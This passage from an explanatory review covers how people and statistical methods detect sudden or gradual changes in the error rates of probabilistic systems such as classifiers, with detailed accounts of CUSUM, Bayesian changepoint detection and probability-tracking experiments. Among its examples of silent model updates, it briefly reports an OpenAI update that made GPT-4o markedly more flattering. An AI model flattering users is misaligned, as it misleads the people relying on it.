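# How well people notice gradual and sudden changes in probabilistic systems

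## What counts as a change in a system that is sometimes wrong anyway?

Many systems people depend on, such as weather forecasts, spam filters, medical tests and programs that name the objects in a photograph, are right most of the time and wrong some of the time. Users mostly learn how often these systems err by using them. The systems are probabilistic, meaning that nobody can say in advance which output will be wrong, and only the proportion of errors over many outputs is stable. That proportion can also change. If a supplier replaces the software or the surroundings change, a system that erred one time in twenty may start to err one time in ten. Psychologists have studied how people track changing probabilities, engineers have studied how operators respond to automation that gets better or worse, and statisticians have worked out how quickly anyone could detect such a change.

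Noticing a change in a system's error rate is like noticing that someone has swapped a coin that lands tails 10% of the time for one that lands tails 20% of the time, where tails stands for an error. A single tails is weak evidence of a swap, because it is only twice as likely with the new coin as with the old one. An observer who thought a swap 1% likely before the toss should now think it just under 2% likely, and three tails in a row would raise the figure only to about 7.5%. Even ten tosses often fail to distinguish the coins, since the old coin shows two or more tails about 26% of the time and the new coin shows one or none about 38% of the time. Detecting the change reliably therefore takes a long sequence of tosses.

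We can replace the coin with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. This one labels vessels or vehicles for an operator who has to act on the labels. At first 5% of its labels are wrong, so its reliability, the probability that its next output is correct, is 95%. Then the error rate rises to 10%, either at once or evenly over 1,000 checked decisions, meaning decisions where the operator later learns whether the label was right. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, treats such checking as possible in principle for a classifier of enemy vehicles, though it may happen rarely in the field. Either way, the classifier ends up still right nine times in ten. When it labels a truck as a tank, the operator can't tell whether the old system would have made the same error, and even a perfect observer would need many checked decisions to tell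 the two error rates apart.

Statisticians call this kind of problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes it as a random process, a change point at which the process's statistics shift, and a decision maker who watches the process and has to declare the change. Declaring a change that has happened is a hit, and declaring one that has not is a false alarm. The detection delay of a hit is the number of observations between the change and its detection. Trying to shorten the delay makes false alarms more likely. Someone who declares a change at the first observation avoids any delay but will almost always be wrong. In a worked example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one rule detects the change 60 observations after it happens, and an attempt to detect it sooner produces a false alarm at observation 112. Sixty observations take two months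 at one a day and one second at sixty a second. For the operator of the classifier, each checked decision is one observation, so the same delay could last an afternoon or a whole deployment, depending on how often decisions are checked.

### Sudden or gradual, announced or silent

How fast the probability moved is one matter, and whether anyone told the user is another. The two are independent, which gives four cases.

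| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new version with release notes | A model replaced overnight, with no notice |
| Gradual | A system whose maker declares that it keeps learning | Slow decay that nobody mentions |

People often confuse a gradual change with a sudden one that is discovered gradually. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, describes "model drift" as quiet and gradual, but its example is a travel assistant that starts to ignore one of its instructions now and then after an unannounced model update. The change happened all at once, when the new model replaced the old one. It was discovered gradually because occasional errors take weeks to lower satisfaction scores.

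In ordinary usage, drift is a gradual change with no single moment at which it happens, but machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" for instantaneous changes too. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as the distance between its start and its end, so an abrupt drift has width zero. It also separates "gradual" drift, where old and new conditions coexist and the new ones take a growing share, from "incremental" drift, where a single condition evolves continuously. The classifier that worsens evenly over 1,000 decisions is incremental in this sense. The two kinds can look identical to an operator who learns only whether each label is right or wrong. If each image goes at random to one of two models, with error rates of 5% and 10%, and the second model's share rises evenly from zero to 100%, the chance of a wrong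 label rises exactly as it would if a single model's error rate rose evenly from 5% to 10%.

Real cases don't always fit the table neatly, because several sudden changes can together look like one slow decline. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium, so that the model did less thinking before it answered. This change was sudden and announced, since a dialog in the product explained it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on April 7. On March 26, it had also shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. This change was unannounced because nobody knew about the bug. A third change followed on April 16.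 Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a purer example of a sudden, silent change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly gave the web version the same prompt in October 2025, asking it to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. The scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. xAI had documented no new version, and the mean score through the programmers' interface had not changed. Two measurements two weeks apart cannot prove that the shift happened overnight, but the most likely cause would produce a sudden change. Musk shared a post about an update to the system prompt, the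 standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question.

A change can also be partly announced. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025, and made it markedly more flattering, it published release notes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those notes contained too little about the change, and the company had not drawn attention to the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began to withdraw the new version on April 28. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat", which programmers use to call a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented all of them, but a program using the name would have shown its users nothing new. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) likewise found that notice of a retired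 model appeared in changelogs and on deprecation pages but never in the model's own responses. Even a documented change is therefore silent for people who receive no notice of it, such as a ship's crew who have never seen the supplier's changelog.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, is a military example of gradual, announced change. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, describes it in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) as a system that learns from every mission. Specialists download mission data, analyse it ashore and use it to update the files that hold the model's learned parameters, which now takes hours instead of weeks. Learning on board in almost real time is still a goal, so operators probably get something closer to a series of small jumps than to continuous change. If they are told only that the system keeps learning, they know its behaviour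 will change, but not when, by how much, or in which direction for a given kind of target.

The best evidence for silent decay comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, choosing data without abrupt changes. They trained the models on a year of records and then tested them at random later dates, without retraining. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairings. The models predicted quantities rather than labels, so this figure does not carry over directly to a vessel classifier. It also includes sudden declines. Some models stayed accurate for a year or more and then deteriorated abruptly, although nothing in the data marked the moment and another type of model stayed accurate on the same data throughout.

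### What it is that changes

A model's error rate depends on both the model and its circumstances, so it can change when either does, and a model can get worse even if nobody has altered it.

The most obvious thing that can change is the model, which in a deployed system includes many of the components around it. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety filter, or to the rules that route requests between models, as a silent update even if the model's parameters stay the same.

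The mix of cases can also change while the right answer for any given case stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Cars are still cars in rain and snow, but the detector's training included no pictures of them in that weather. Suppose that the vessel classifier mislabels 4% of ships in clear weather and 14% in fog. If traffic is the same every day, its overall error rate is 5% when one day in ten is foggy and 10% when six days in ten are. The error rate doubles even though the classifier performs exactly as well as before in each kind of weather. *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025) reports a version of this problem in a set of mine-hunting underwater vehicles, which began to produce false positives when the US Navy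 moved them from one area to another.

The third possibility is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, which is concept drift in the strict sense. If a militia starts to mount weapons on a familiar type of fishing boat, "civilian" is often no longer the correct label for an image of one. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in radiology, mentions changes in diagnostic protocols, after which the same visible signs on a scan may no longer count as disease. The review also lists a change in how common each answer is, as when an epidemic makes one diagnosis more frequent.

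That last kind of shift can make accuracy figures very misleading. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The first version of their study had used only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, pointed out that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". That change sharply lowered accuracy on a list of primes and would have sharply raised it on a list of composites. The model's behaviour had certainly changed, but whether it had become less reliable depended on what people asked it.

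A monitor that looks only at a model's inputs cannot tell a harmless change from one that makes the predictions wrong. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts which customers a web shop is about to lose. If the shop advertises to young people, the average age of its customers falls, but the predictions stay sound. The predictions go wrong if a competitor advertises to young people and the shop's young customers visit less often. Both events shift the inputs, and telling them apart requires knowing who actually left, which may take a month or a year to find out. A later survey, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), adds that some failures produce no detectable shift.

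### Three meanings of noticing

Noticing a change may mean reporting it, as when an operator says that a classifier has got worse, and experimenters measure this with a button or a question. Noticing may also mean revising an estimate, for instance from a 5% error rate last month to 8% now, which they measure with a number on a scale. Or it may mean acting differently, such as checking more of the labels before relying on them, which they measure by counting how often people follow the system. Hits, false alarms and detection delay are easy to apply to reports but harder to apply to an estimate that rises gradually, since there may be no moment at which the person detected the change.

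The three senses of noticing do not always occur together. An operator may grow warier after a few bad labels without thinking that the system has changed. Another may hear a rumour about a new version, confidently report a change, and still accept every label as before. A result about one sense of noticing is therefore weak evidence about the others.

An experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, captures only the third. Paid online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. Workers who accepted everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and to make a profit they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through 150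 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had judged correctly, the teams did worse than teams with no update, because the workers had to learn the pattern of errors again. Their earnings show that their behaviour lagged behind the change, but not whether they could have said that something had happened or what accuracy they would have guessed.

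Military operators are exposed to this problem because they form their expectations in training and on past missions, often with an earlier version of the system. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, contrasts the Pentagon's older AI systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which change constantly. But even a fixed model can come to perform differently, as the mine-hunting vehicles show, and the fixed systems are now changing faster too. Beck and Plumb say that updating the mine-hunting models took six months before the Navy adopted new tools and a few days afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports a $99.7 million contract in 2026 to make updates within days routine. An operator who learned to accept a classifier's labels when 5% were wrong, and still accepts them all when 10% are wrong, acts on twice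 as many wrong labels as before.

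## How much evidence would a perfect observer need?

An ideal observer is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the evidence, and it provides a benchmark for human performance. In the classifier example, its inputs include the error rates before and after a change (5% and 10%) and whether each label is correct. It makes no counting errors, and the only unknown is when a change happens.

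The simplest way to use checked decisions is to count the errors. A batch of 50 decisions contains 2.5 errors on average at the old rate and 5 at the new one. Someone who reports a change whenever a batch contains at least five errors will raise a false alarm in about 10% of batches at the old rate and miss the change in about 43% of batches at the new rate. Larger batches make both mistakes less common, but only gradually. Keeping each to about 5% takes a batch of roughly 300 decisions.

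Batches are also a clumsy way to use the evidence. A cluster of errors may be split between two batches and look harmless in each, and the observer can't judge the count until the batch is full. A better rule would weigh each output as it arrives.

### Adding up the evidence

An error, like tails in the coin example, is twice as likely after the change as before it. A correct label is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. An observer can combine several outputs by multiplying these ratios or by adding their logarithms, which are called log-likelihood ratios. With natural logarithms, each error adds 0.693 to the evidence for a change and each correct label subtracts 0.054, so about 13 correct labels cancel one error.

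Adding up these numbers from the first day onwards would not work well, because a good record would count against later evidence. After 1,000 decisions at the old error rate the total would stand at about −17 on average, and the classifier would have to run at the new rate for about 800 decisions just to bring the total back to zero. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero:

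1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Add 0.693 for a wrong label and subtract 0.054 for a correct one.
3. If the total is now negative, set it back to zero.
4. Report a change when the total reaches a threshold, h.

The observer doesn't know when the change happened, or whether it happened at all. With the reset, the test in effect tries every possible starting point and keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence of a change. A total of zero means that no recent stretch of outputs favours a change.

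If errors come regularly, one in every twenty labels, the 19 correct labels between them subtract 1.03, enough to bring the total back to zero before the next error. If one in every ten labels is an error, the total gains about 0.21 every ten labels. The total tends to climb when the error rate is above 7.2%.

Walter Shewhart's industrial control charts, which preceded Page's, raised an alarm based on the latest measurement alone. *Quickest Change Detection* points out that this can make the delay unacceptably long when the change is small. Such a chart would be useless for a classifier whose outputs are simply right or wrong, because it could only raise an alarm at every error or never.

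Page's CUSUM rule was practical, and *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts how it was later proved optimal. No rule can have the shortest delay for every possible change point. For example, someone who always reports a change at decision 500 can't be beaten if the change comes at decision 499. So in 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging rules by their average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable change point after the least favourable run of earlier outputs. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rarer, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it has exactly the best worst-case delay for any permitted frequency of false alarms. An operator may still beat CUSUM by luck or with outside knowledge, such as a rumour of an update, but not dependably from the outputs alone.

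### How long the best rule takes

The delay depends on how much evidence an average decision supplies. That quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell one probability distribution from another. After the change, one decision in ten is an error, so the average gain per decision is

K1 = 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.021.

Before the change, the average decision counts against a change by

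K0 = 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693 ≈ 0.017.

Both are tiny beside the 0.693 that a single error contributes.

In *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011) derive formulas that turn these quantities into waiting times. False alarms are on average about (e^h − h − 1)/K0 decisions apart, and the average delay after a change is about (h − 1 + e^−h)/K1 decisions. They also prove that CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so the user can choose only how often this happens. If one false alarm per 1,000 checked decisions is acceptable, the first formula gives a threshold of 3.03, and the second then gives a delay of about 100 decisions. During that delay the classifier makes about ten errors, five more than at the old rate.

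These figures are approximate because the formulas are exact only for processes that move continuously. A classifier's total moves in jumps, and an error usually carries it past the threshold rather than exactly to it. A threshold slightly below 3.03 would give the desired spacing with about the same delay. The delay given is for the worst case, where the total is zero when the change comes. If earlier errors have already raised the total to 1, the average delay falls to about 83.

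The same formulas give the delays for other changes from a 5% error rate:

| New error rate | Evidence per decision (K1) | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 decisions | Delay with one per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.004 | about 260 | about 710 |
| 10% | 0.021 | about 100 | about 200 |
| 20% | 0.140 | about 26 | about 42 |
| 30% | 0.324 | about 13 | about 20 |

Small changes take far longer to detect because the evidence per decision grows roughly with the square of the change. The number of extra errors made before detection varies much less, because small changes also produce extra errors more slowly. With one false alarm per 1,000 decisions, the classifier makes about five extra errors before detection if its error rate rises to 7% or 10%, and between three and four if it rises to 30%.

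Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay in detecting a change, but less than proportionally. For the change from 5% to 10%, making them ten times rarer roughly doubles the delay. A cautious threshold can also lengthen the delay considerably. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that a threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired spacing, here 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 decisions between false alarms. By the formulas above, this threshold would actually put them about 59,000 decisions apart and raise the delay to nearly 290.

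A change can be invisible to the eye and still be detectable in this way. *Quickest Change Detection* plots 500 random numbers with an average of zero, followed by numbers whose average is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change can't be seen in the plot, and a statistical test needed about 500 observations after the change to detect it. Each of these supplied 0.005 units of evidence on average, a quarter of the evidence from a checked decision when the classifier goes from 5% to 10%.

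Real operators seldom know what the new error rate will be. If the change is larger than the one they prepared for, the extra delay can be small. A CUSUM set up to detect a rise to 10% would detect a rise to 30% after about 17 decisions, compared with 13 for one set up to detect a rise to 30%. Lorden also analysed a version of the test that considers every candidate rate and uses the one with the strongest evidence of a change. As false alarms become very rare, its delay approaches that of a test set to the correct rate from the start.

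### Drift

The calculations so far assume that the error rate jumps. If it instead rises evenly from 5% to 10% over 1,000 checked decisions, the early outputs provide almost no evidence of the change. After 100 decisions, the error rate is only 5.5%, and those decisions have provided less than 0.01 units of evidence on average, compared with about 2 units from 100 decisions after the jump.

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to changes that keep growing. Its limit on the detection delay depends on how the total evidence builds up after the change begins. When the error rate rises steadily, its excess over the starting rate is proportional to the time since the rise began. The evidence from each decision is roughly proportional to the square of that excess, so the total evidence grows roughly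 as the cube of time. Doubling the time therefore makes the total nearly eight times as large.

On average, the test detects the jump after about 2.1 units of evidence. The drift takes about 650 checked decisions to provide as much. By then the error rate is a little over 8%, and the classifier has made about 10 extra errors, compared with 5 for the jump. The estimate for the drift is rougher than the one for the jump, because chance plays a larger part over so many decisions. A test that averages one false alarm every 1,000 decisions has a nearly even chance of raising one within 650 decisions when nothing has changed. Alarms raised by chance would shorten the average wait considerably, but an operator would have little reason to believe them.

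An even slower drift causes more extra errors before the operator detects it. If the error rate takes 2,000 decisions to rise from 5% to 10%, the evidence reaches the same level after about 1,000 decisions. By then, the error rate is 7.5% and the classifier has made about 13 extra errors. The error rate at detection is lower than with the faster drift, but the deterioration has gone on for longer.

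Drift also makes the calculation harder. Page's test stores only one number, the current total. Liang and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the change keeps growing, because the weight of each output then depends on how long ago the change began, and later outputs can alter the best estimate of when that was. In one of their examples, the most likely starting point moves from the second observation back to the first once the third and last comes in. Their test therefore keeps a window of past observations and reconsiders the possible starting points each time a new one arrives. An operator without a written record could hardly do the same.

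### Checking one decision in ten

All these delays are counted in checked decisions. Suppose the operator checks only one label in ten, chosen at random. The ideal observer still needs about 100 checked decisions to detect a jump from 5% to 10%, but collecting them now takes about 1,000 labels. The classifier makes about 50 extra errors in that time, and the operator checks only about five of them. At 50 labels a day, the delay grows from two days to twenty.

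Sparse checking also narrows the gap between detection times for sudden and gradual changes. If the drift again takes 1,000 labels, only 100 labels are checked during it, and most of the evidence comes after the error rate has settled at 10%. By the same calculation, detection takes about 1,650 labels, and nearly 60 extra errors occur in that time. The drift now takes less than twice as long to detect as the jump, compared with more than six times as long when every label was checked.

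### How often to expect a change

CUSUM makes no assumption about how often changes happen, but an observer who has some idea of how often they do can use it. Eight errors in 50 checked decisions are about 26 times as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%. Someone who thought it 10% likely that the classifier had changed just before those decisions should now think it about 75% likely, while someone who began at 1% should end at about 21%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same outputs, but only the first has much reason to report a change.

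Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, build this expectation into a method that also doesn't require the old and new error rates in advance. The method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Because the run length is uncertain, the method assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities after every observation.

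For the classifier, each possible run length has its own estimate of the error rate, based only on the outputs since the supposed change. If the last 60 labels include seven errors after a long record of 5%, the chance that the next label is wrong is about 13% if a change occurred 60 labels ago and little more than 5% if there was no change. Once the next label has been checked, the hypotheses under which the actual result was more likely gain weight at the expense of the others. A small share of each hypothesis's weight then moves to a run length of zero, which represents a change that has just occurred, and the rest moves to a run length one longer than before. The forecast for the next label is the average of all the estimates, weighted by the probabilities of their run lengths.

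The small share is called the hazard rate. In the simplest version it is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average number of observations between changes. Adams and MacKay set λ by hand to 250 for 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, and to 1,000 for weekly records of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at the abrupt changes between layers of rock. Uncertainty rose immediately after each change because there were still few relevant measurements.

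*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive, which also makes it quicker to mistake a run of bad luck for a change. *Quickest Change Detection* gives a way to compare this expectation with the data, for an observer who knows both error rates and wants to keep the probability of a false alarm very low. The detection delay is then inversely proportional to the sum of K1 and a term nearly equal to the hazard rate. For the classifier whose error rate goes from 5% to 10%, K1 is 0.021. If changes come once in 1,000 decisions, the hazard rate adds only 0.001, so the delay depends almost entirely on the outputs. If they come once in 50, it adds 0.020, so the passage of time contributes about as much as the outputs.

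The run-length method produces probabilities and a running estimate instead of an alarm, so it can be used to judge the performance of people who revise an estimate as well as people who report changes. It assumes that the error rate is constant between jumps. If the rate drifts, the method can only approximate the drift by giving older outputs less and less weight.

In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) adapted the method for an experiment in which people sorted tilted ellipses into two categories. The probability of one category jumped between five values, from 20% to 80%, every 80 to 120 trials. Their ideal observer has this schedule built in, so its hazard rate is not constant. A change is impossible shortly after the last one and certain by the 120th trial. Norton and colleagues did not tell participants how often the probability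 would change or which values it could take. They therefore also built versions of the observer with wrong assumptions about the schedule or the range of probabilities, and much simpler rules that do not track run lengths, and tested which of these models behaved most like people.

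## How do people keep track of a probability that changes?

People in the experiment by Norton and colleagues behaved more like someone keeping a running average of the last few outcomes than like the ideal observer. Many psychologists think people track changing probabilities in roughly this way. Others think people keep an estimate until it no longer fits what they see, then replace it. Someone keeping a running average could follow a classifier's error rate from 5% to 10% without ever thinking that it had changed, whereas someone who replaces an estimate has at least concluded that the old one was wrong.

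### A running average

The standard formula for a running average of this kind is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

For the classifier, the outcome is 1 if a label is wrong and 0 if it is right. After each label, the estimate moves toward the outcome by a fraction of the difference between them. This fraction is the learning rate, α. If the estimate is 5% and α is 0.05, a wrong label raises the estimate to 9.75% (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975) and a correct one lowers it to 4.75%. As long as one label in twenty is wrong, these movements cancel out on average.

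Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, also write the rule as a weighted average of all past outcomes, in which recent ones count for more. At a learning rate of 0.05, an outcome loses half its weight after about 14 more outcomes. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, the estimate therefore takes about 14 checked decisions, on average, to cover half the gap. But it is also unstable. Even if the error rate, p, never changes, the estimate varies with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α) × p(1 − p)), which is about 3.5 percentage points here. A lower learning rate makes the estimate steadier but slower:

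| Learning rate | Outcomes needed to close half the gap | Standard deviation at a constant 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 14 | 3.5 points |
| 0.17 | 4 | 6.6 points |

Slow drift is easier for the delta rule to follow. If the error rate rises evenly from 5% to 10% over 1,000 checked decisions, an estimate with a learning rate of 0.01 soon lags by about 100 decisions, or half a percentage point, so it is about 9.5% when the drift ends. But the rule stores only the current estimate, so someone who relied on it alone would have no earlier estimate to compare it with.

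Norton and colleagues found an average learning rate of 0.17, the last in the table, when people classified ellipses by pressing a key. In a second task, where people first set a line to mark the boundary between the categories, the average was 0.22. Both rates correspond to a memory of only about four to seven trials, although the probability stayed the same for about 100 trials at a time. The line settings also kept shifting during these stable periods. People also leaned towards 50%. In the key-press task, the best-fitting model combined the running average, weighted at 58%, with a constant probability of 50%, weighted at 42%, so a true probability of 80% had the same effect as an unadjusted probability of 67%.

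This result supports the delta rule but doesn't prove it, because a far more flexible version of the run-length model, which allowed for mistaken beliefs about the timing and range of the changes, fitted equally well. Norton and colleagues prefer the delta rule because it is simpler. If people used such a high learning rate to track a classifier's error rate, chance would move their estimates by more than the difference between 5% and 10%.

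### Learning faster after a surprise

A person could avoid the choice between speed and steadiness by using a high learning rate only when something seems to have changed. Nassar and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2010. *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* uses it to describe people who place a bucket where they expect a bag to fall. The bags land around a central point, which occasionally jumps. After each bag, the model sets the learning rate to

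α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ.

Here Ω is the probability that a change point has just occurred, and τ is the person's uncertainty about the central point, relative to the scatter of the bags. Uncertainty is highest just after a change, when the person has seen few bags from the new location. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* explains how Ω rises briefly after a surprising outcome.

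A single bag can be very strong evidence of a change. Suppose the bags can land anywhere from 0 to 300, with a standard deviation of 25 around a central point that jumps once every 100 drops on average, and let τ be 0.05. A bag that lands exactly where the person expected leaves the learning rate at about 0.05. One that lands 100 units away makes a change 86% likely and raises the learning rate to 0.87, so the bucket moves almost all the way to where the bag landed.

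A wrong label can't be nearly as surprising. Suppose a classifier's error rate also changes once in 100 labels, and the new rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the estimated error rate is 5%, one error raises the probability of a change to only about 9%, and the learning rate rises to just 0.14. Results from bucket tasks are therefore a poor guide to how quickly people notice a change in a system whose outputs are either right or wrong.

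Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, linked the delta rule to Adams and MacKay's run-length method. They replaced the full set of run lengths with a few, each with its own delta rule, and longer run lengths had lower learning rates. Weighting these rules by how probable a recent change seems gives nearly the same estimates with much less calculation. They reported that a small number of rules also matched human performance best. However, Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018), in *Correction*, fixed an error that altered some of the results.

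The two-kernel delta rule is even simpler. It keeps a slow average and a fast one, and uses the fast one only when the two differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, the threshold is 31 percentage points, and both averages start at 5%. These settings are close to those that Strickland and colleagues fitted to one group judging an automated aid. After one error, the slow average is 8% and the fast one is 38%. The difference is just under the threshold, so the person's estimate is 8%. A second error in a row raises the fast average to 60%, and the estimate jumps there. If the next label is correct, the averages move close enough together for the estimate to fall back to 10%. Two errors in a row can easily happen by chance, so a person using this rule would sometimes make the same jump when the error rate hadn't changed.

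### Estimates that stay put and then jump

In 1964 Robinson had people move a lever to show their current estimate of a changing probability. In *The Perception of Probability* (2014), Gallistel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a computer. Ten participants each made about 10,000 draws from a box of red and green rings, using a slider to show what share of the rings they thought was green. They knew that another box might replace this one without notice, and they could click one button to report a change and another to take the report back.

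Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, describe similar results from both experiments. People left the lever or slider alone for long stretches, sometimes more than 100 observations, and then moved it. Many moves were tiny, but after a large change in the probability, some crossed most of the scale. The median estimates were close to the true values over the whole range. Typically, it would have taken about 100 more observations to show that a participant's estimate was off. Participants in the 2014 experiment also reported substantial changes quickly and reliably, and sometimes withdrew a report after seeing more rings.

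Participants left the slider still for dozens of draws and also made large jumps. An ordinary delta rule can't reproduce both patterns. With a high learning rate, its estimate changes sharply after every draw, and with a low one, it can't cross the scale in a single move. Small moves were the most common, which is evidence against the idea that participants held still because they were reluctant to move the slider for a small correction.

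Gallistel and colleagues proposed a model named after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". It keeps a list of past change points and the estimated probability after each. After every outcome, it measures how badly the current estimate fits the outcomes since the last change point. This misfit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed frequency and the estimate, multiplied by the number of outcomes. If the misfit is below a threshold, the estimate doesn't change. For example, suppose a classifier's estimated error rate is 5% and there have been 40 labels since the last change point. Three errors would give a misfit of 0.23, and five would give 1.7. With a threshold of 1, the model would re-examine its estimate after five errors but not after three.

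The closer look can have one of three results:

- The estimate was rough because it rested on only a few outcomes. The model recalculates it from all those since the last change point.
- The probability has changed again. The model adds a change point at the most likely place and bases the new estimate only on what came after it.
- The last change point was a mistake. The model deletes it and returns to the longer record before it.

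For example, someone who sees four errors in ten labels might conclude that a classifier's error rate had jumped from 5% to 40%. If only two of the next 50 labels were wrong, bad luck would better explain the four errors, and the person could go back to an estimate based on the whole record.

In the model, recalculations produce the many small moves, new change points produce the large jumps, and deletions correspond to clicks on the "take it back" button. According to Ricci and Gallistel, the model's hit rate, false-alarm rate and detection delays were similar to those of the participants. Both the model and the participants needed less evidence to report a change when changes were frequent, though the model was quicker to learn how frequent they were.

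Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) reanalyzed their 2017 version of the experiment in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*. The eleven participants each made about 10,000 draws, earned money for accuracy, and knew how often to expect a change. They moved the slider on only 8.8% of draws, although the ideal observer's estimate changed at least slightly after every draw.

Participants' estimates were accurate on average, but most individuals' estimates were not. Some people answered too close to 50% and others too close to 0% or 100%, and these biases largely cancelled out. Khaw and colleagues fitted curves to the answers. When the ideal estimate was 10%, the curves give a typical answer of about 26% for the participant who leaned most towards 50%, and about 2% for the participant at the other extreme. When the ideal estimate was 5%, they give 21% and 0.6%. The error rate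 an operator reports could therefore be far from the true rate and still rise when the true rate rises.

### Steps in response to a smooth change

In most of these experiments the probability changed in jumps, which may be why the participants' estimates moved in steps. Ricci and Gallistel therefore made it change smoothly. Their nine participants made 10,000 draws each. They knew that the share of green rings would change, but not whether it would change suddenly or gradually. For four of them, the share followed a sine wave between 0% and 100% that repeated every 200 draws. For the other five, it stayed constant for long stretches and then moved smoothly to a new level.

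All nine still moved the slider in steps. They held it for almost as long while the probability was changing in the second condition (27 draws on average) as while it was constant (about 30). Participants with the sine wave moved the slider more than twice as often as the others, an average of 785 times compared with 349. Even so, the true share of green rings typically changed by about 12 percentage points between moves. The longest hold by any participant lasted 711 draws.

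Ricci and Gallistel removed the buttons for reporting changes, because there were no sudden changes to report. Instead, they measured how long participants took to first move the slider the right way after the probability changed direction or a constant stretch began or ended. By this measure, participants detected 92% of these events, with a median delay of 29 draws. This overstates detection, since someone who moved the slider at random would also soon move it the right way. The measure also has no equivalent of a false alarm.

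People who respond in steps to a smooth change may still know that it is smooth. After the experiment, all four participants for whom the probability followed a sine wave remarked, unprompted, that it had changed periodically. Ricci and Gallistel still think that the underlying estimate changes in steps, even when people realise the change is gradual. They suggest that people could work out the trend from remembered steps. Someone who remembers an error rate of 5% at decision 0 and 7% at decision 400 can infer that it is rising by half a point every 100 decisions. If people detect drift this way, they need at least two steps to recognise it, and a drift that has prompted only one step would seem like a sudden change.

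The experiment can't show whether this happens with slow drift. The sine wave moved by one percentage point per draw on average, 200 times as fast as a classifier's error rate that rises from 5% to 10% over 1,000 decisions.

### How much of the pattern comes from the slider?

Participants could keep their last estimate by clicking "Next", where the cursor already was. To change it, they had to move the cursor to the slider, drag it and return to "Next". Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, investigated whether this extra effort helped produce the steps.

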